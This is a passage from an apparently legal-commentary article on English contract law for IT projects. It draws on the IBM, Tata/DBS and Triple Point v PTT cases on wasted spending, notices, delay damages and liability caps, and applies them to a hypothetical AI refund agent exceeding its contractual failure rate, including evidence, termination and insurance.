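The insurer claimed £128 million for money wasted on the project. Only about £34 million of that had gone to IBM. Another £42 million was loan interest, and much of the rest had paid for contractors and consultants.

English law tries to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept the contract. Damages therefore usually cover its lost profits or savings. A party that can't prove those may claim what it spent instead, because courts presume that it would at least have earned its spending back. The other side can rebut that presumption by showing that the project would have lost money even without the breach.

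Under the contract, neither side was liable for loss of profit, revenue or savings. IBM argued that wasted spending was only another way of measuring those losses, and the High Court agreed. It rejected the £128 million claim and awarded £15.9 million for the extra cost of the delays, or £13.0 million after subtracting IBM's invoice.

In April 2022 the Court of Appeal reversed the decision on wasted spending. Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, reports that the judges called the High Court's step from one kind of loss to the other "an unjustified leap of reasoning". The clause listed many excluded losses, but not wasted spending. Simmons & Simmons' *Developments in contract* adds that the court compared the clause with one from an earlier catering case that did name wasted spending. If IBM abandoned the contract, the customer was likely to want to recover its spending, so a clause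 excluding that claim had to be clear.

The wasted spending was about £122 million, but a cap on IBM's liability for building the system reduced the net award to £80.5 million. The insurer wanted to add a second cap, for the ten years of running the system, which would have raised the total to £96 million. The court refused because the project never reached that stage. The UK Supreme Court later refused IBM permission to appeal (*Permission to Appeal*, 2023).

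The High Court had already excluded about £5.4 million of the claim for lack of proof. Of this, £4.7 million had been charged by a consultancy whose directors and shareholders included the insurer's chief information officer. The court excluded the whole sum because an internal audit had found that the insurer had no independent record of the days the consultancy's staff had worked. It also removed £701,551 that a recruitment agency had charged above its agreed rates. Some of the people who had approved the agency's bills were its own contractors.

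### The report that nobody sent

A buyer that skips a form can also lose money it is owed. In 2012, Tata Consultancy Services agreed to run the processes behind Britain's criminal record checks for the Disclosure and Barring Service and to build a digital system to replace them. The project ran late, and the agency claimed £1.592 million in delay payments, which are sums agreed in advance for each day a milestone is late.

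Under the contract in *Disclosure and Barring Service v Tata Consultancy Services Ltd*, if the supplier missed a milestone through its own fault, the agency "shall promptly issue a Non-conformance Report" and "will then have" certain options, including collecting delay payments. The agency never issued a report, and in April 2025 the Court of Appeal confirmed that it could not collect the payments.

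The agency argued that "promptly" was too vague for such a harsh result, and that another clause stated much more clearly when Tata would lose its own claims. According to A&O Shearman's *DBS, Delay And Decoding Conditions Precedent* (2025), the judges gave the second point some weight but decided that the words "if" and "then" were clear enough. The report also had a practical purpose, because Tata would have learned from it what to fix before having to pay.

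Tata had also missed a notice, a report due within five working days of announcing a delay. But the trial judge found in 2024 that both sides had behaved as though the deadline no longer mattered, and he did not let the agency rely on it. *Judgment in delay case*, by the agency's lawyers at Bristows, understandably calls this approach generous. Neither side could have predicted from the contract that Tata's missed notice would be excused and the agency's would not.

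Being forgiven did not help Tata much. It had claimed £110 million for delay and had to show that it would have met the milestones if the agency had caused no delay, but the judge could not rely on its expert's analysis of the delays. He held the agency responsible for three months of delay and found that it had also wrongly removed part of the work. Slaughter and May's *TCS v DBS* (2024) explains that the removal was wrongful partly because the agency skipped the steps for agreeing on a repair plan. Tata received £2.4 million for the delay and the removal.

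The agency's claim over quality also failed. The judge accepted that the software fell short in several ways, but the agency had not shown that those faults caused the losses it claimed. It did win £4.6 million that Tata had agreed to pay under a contract change. Each side had claimed more than £100 million, but after a separate dispute over charges, the agency owed Tata just under £5 million.

The retailer already grades 1,500 conversations a month. Its contract can provide that emailing the results to a named person at the supplier meets every requirement to give notice of poor performance. It can also provide that a late notice reduces a claim only by the loss the delay caused.

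### Agreed damages for delay

With an agreed sum, the buyer doesn't have to prove what each late day cost. But in *Triple Point v PTT*, the parties disagreed about whether agreed sums were due on work that was never delivered. The Thai energy company PTT ordered a commodity-trading system from Triple Point in 2013, with damages of 0.1% of the value of undelivered work for each day of delay, 4 Pump Court (2021) reports. Triple Point finished the first two stages 149 days late, which at that rate comes to 14.9% of their price. PTT ended the contract in March 2015 with much of the rest undelivered.

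The Court of Appeal allowed agreed damages only for the work that Triple Point had finished. In *Triple Point Technology, Inc (Respondent) v PTT Public Company Ltd (Appellant)* (2021), the UK Supreme Court rejected this as out of step with commercial reality. Agreed damages normally build up until the contract ends, after which the buyer must prove its losses in the ordinary way. The agreed damages also counted toward the contract's cap.

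The contract lifted the cap for negligence. By three votes to two, the court decided that this included careless performance of the contract itself. The two dissenting judges thought this reading left almost nothing for the cap to limit.

Under wording like PTT's, the refund agent's supplier could rely on the cap if it tested carefully and still missed the agreed failure rate, but not if it never tested what happens when the carrier's database is down. Suppliers will probably try to delete the word "negligence", and buyers should watch for that.

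### A £2 million overpayment under two clauses

Suppose a British retailer runs the same agent under English law, and nobody grades its work. The contract allows unauthorized refunds in 1% of conversations, but the agent makes them in 5%. At 50,000 conversations a month and £40 per refund, the excess is 2,000 refunds, or £80,000, a month. After 25 months, the agent has paid out £2.5 million in unauthorized refunds. The contract allowed £500,000 of that, so the excess is £2 million.

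The retailer has also spent £120,000 tracing the payments and lost £300,000 in expected wage savings. The supplier's fee is £90,000 a month.

Clause A copies the exclusion from IBM's contract and caps liability for all other losses at twelve months' fees. Clause B has a much higher cap, but its list of excluded losses includes "payments made to customers".

| | Loss | Clause A | Clause B |
|---|---|---|---|
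| Overpaid refunds | £2,000,000 | £2,000,000 | excluded |
| Tracing the payments | £120,000 | £120,000 | £120,000 |
| Savings not made | £300,000 | excluded | excluded |
| Total before the cap | £2,420,000 | £2,120,000 | £120,000 |
| Cap | | £1,080,000 | £5,000,000 |
| **The retailer receives** | | **£1,080,000** | **£120,000** |

A buyer that negotiates only the size of the cap would choose clause B and recover a ninth as much.

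Even under clause A, the supplier could argue that the £2 million is lost revenue and therefore excluded, because accountants subtract refunds from revenue. The ruling against IBM helps the retailer, because money paid to somebody who had no right to it is not obviously on the list of excluded losses. However, the Tata judge looked at the substance of a loss. Tata had claimed £77.3 million as "loss of revenue" for cost reductions that came late, and the judge treated that as lost profit and excluded it, according to Quadrant Chambers' *Tata Consultancy Services Limited v Disclosure and Barring Service*. The retailer can avoid this dispute by including a sentence in the contract that lets it recover refunds the agent should not have paid.

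The cap can also be smaller than it looks. Speed and Glass's *Liability Caps and Exclusion clauses considered again by the TCC* quotes Tata's contract, which limited delay payments to 10% of the charges for building the system. The general cap was the greater of £10 million and the charges for the twelve months before the event that gave rise to the claim. Without a fixed minimum like that, the cap on a claim over an agent that began overpaying after three months of service would be £270,000. RPC's *Limitation and exclusion of liability* (2024) explains that the parties had to ask the judge whether the clause set a single cap or several.

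Credits may also count toward the cap. If the supplier has already paid £400,000 in credits for unauthorized refunds, and the cap works as PTT's did, only £680,000 of the £1.08 million is left. The retailer should ask for a separate cap for overpaid refunds, high enough to cover a bad year.

The supplier will also ask why the retailer didn't check its own refunds for 25 months. English courts do not compensate a buyer for losses it could reasonably have avoided, which would put much of the second year's £960,000 in doubt under either clause.

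### Proving the failure rate

By the time a dispute reaches trial, witnesses have often forgotten much of what happened. In *Tata Consultancy Services Ltd v Disclosure and Barring Service*, 25 witnesses gave live evidence about events five to seven years earlier, and the judge found most of their memories vague unless a document prompted them. A language model can't testify about why it made a purchase, so records matter even more in disputes about AI behavior.

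| Record | What the retailer can show with it | What the supplier can show with it |
|---|---|---|
| Each conversation, with the order and carrier data the agent received | Which refunds broke the rules, and their value | The retailer's data was missing or wrong |
| The model version, instructions and settings in use on each date | The failures began when the supplier changed something | They began when the retailer changed its policy |
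| Random samples, with the grading rules and each grader's verdict | The failure rate was over the limit | The sample or the grading was unfair |
| Notices and replies | It gave a warning and time to fix the problem | It reported the retailer's delays on time |

Each side should keep its own copy of the records, with customers' names and addresses removed where possible. Both should keep them for at least six years, the usual time limit for contract claims in England.

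The retailer can estimate its loss from a sample of the 1.25 million conversations in those 25 months. In the IBM case, the two accounting experts agreed that sampling was a proper way to check the insurer's costs. If the retailer grades 1,500 conversations drawn at random from the whole period and finds 75 unauthorized refunds, the rate is 5%, give or take about 1.1 percentage points. On 1.25 million conversations at £40, that margin is £550,000 either way, so the loss could be anywhere from about £1.45 million to £2.55 million. Grading 6,000 conversations would halve the margin. At six minutes each, the extra 4,500 would take 450 hours, which is modest for a claim of this size.

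The supplier's best defense is that somebody else caused the failures. Suppose the carrier's database was down during 2% of conversations, and the agent wrongly paid in a quarter of those. These wrong payments account for half a percentage point of the 5% failure rate. Excluding all conversations during the outage, the rate is 4.5 / 98, or 4.6%, which is still far over the limit. The supplier would be in the same position as Tata, which could show that the other side caused some delay but not that it would otherwise have met its dates. The supplier also agreed that the agent would hand over when the record doesn't respond, so these failures are its own fault.

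### One bad refund and a broken promise

A single conversation can look terrible in court without justifying termination. Suppose the agent refunded £190 to a man who wrote that he had stolen the order number, and the contract permits 500 unauthorized refunds a month. If this refund was within that limit, the supplier has kept its promise, and a retailer that terminates over it has probably breached the contract itself.

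A proven rate is much stronger evidence. An agent at the 1% limit would have almost no chance of making 75 unauthorized refunds in a sample of 1,500. The failure is also serious when measured against the contract as a whole, the standard Indiana's highest court applied to IBM's repeated missed targets. Naming the trigger in the contract, such as missing the service level three months in a row, also helps because no judge then has to decide what is "material".

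Some single events can still justify ending the contract if its terms allow it. The obvious examples are exposing another customer's data and making a payment that exceeds a limit set in the payment software, because the contract permits neither. Even then, a first breach that the supplier fixes within a day is a weak reason to end a five-year contract unless the clause explicitly allows termination for it.

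Once the trigger has occurred, the retailer should go slowly enough to avoid Felleskjøpet's mistakes.

1. It sends a notice that states the clause, the three monthly counts and the versions graded, and gives the supplier 30 days to bring the rate back under the limit.
2. It sends the conversations back to its staff, if the contract allows this without ending the agreement. Refunds are then safe while the lawyers argue, and the supplier can prove its repair on recorded cases.
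3. After 30 days it grades a new sample of 1,500 and decides again, on the new figures, whether to leave.
4. If the agent still fails, it ends the contract within a couple of weeks, on the same ground that it gave in the first notice.

If the retailer wants to give the supplier more time, it should say in the same message that it reserves its right to terminate for the failures so far. IBM took up to 14 days to act on what it believed was a right to terminate, and the judge thought that reasonable for a contract of that size. Felleskjøpet let the work continue for weeks after the delay damages had reached their limit, and lost its right to terminate.

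### Insurance for AI performance

Under clause A, the retailer's recoverable losses exceed the cap by £1.04 million, and insurance can cover some of that gap. The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover for the performance of AI systems since 2018, under the name aiSure. It assesses a system before insuring it and pays if performance later falls below an agreed level. Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy in 2025 with insurers at Lloyd's of London. It also assesses the system first, and the policy pays if the system later performs worse than it did in that assessment, for example if a chatbot's rate of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%.

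The refund agent's failures could be too small to trigger such a policy. Its unauthorized refunds rose from the promised 1% to 5%, and this four-point increase cost £2 million. If the insurer pays only after overall accuracy falls by ten points, the retailer would get nothing. The retailer should ask for a trigger that matches the contract's limits for each class of failure, and check whether the policy covers money paid to fraudsters or only customers' claims against the retailer.

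An insurer, like a judge, has to compare the agent's performance with a starting point. It will want the acceptance test, a record of the version tested, and regular graded samples since then. If the supplier replaces the model without telling anyone, the insurer can argue that it never agreed to cover the new one. So the policy should cover a new version once it passes the contract's retest, and the retailer should send the insurer the results of each retest.
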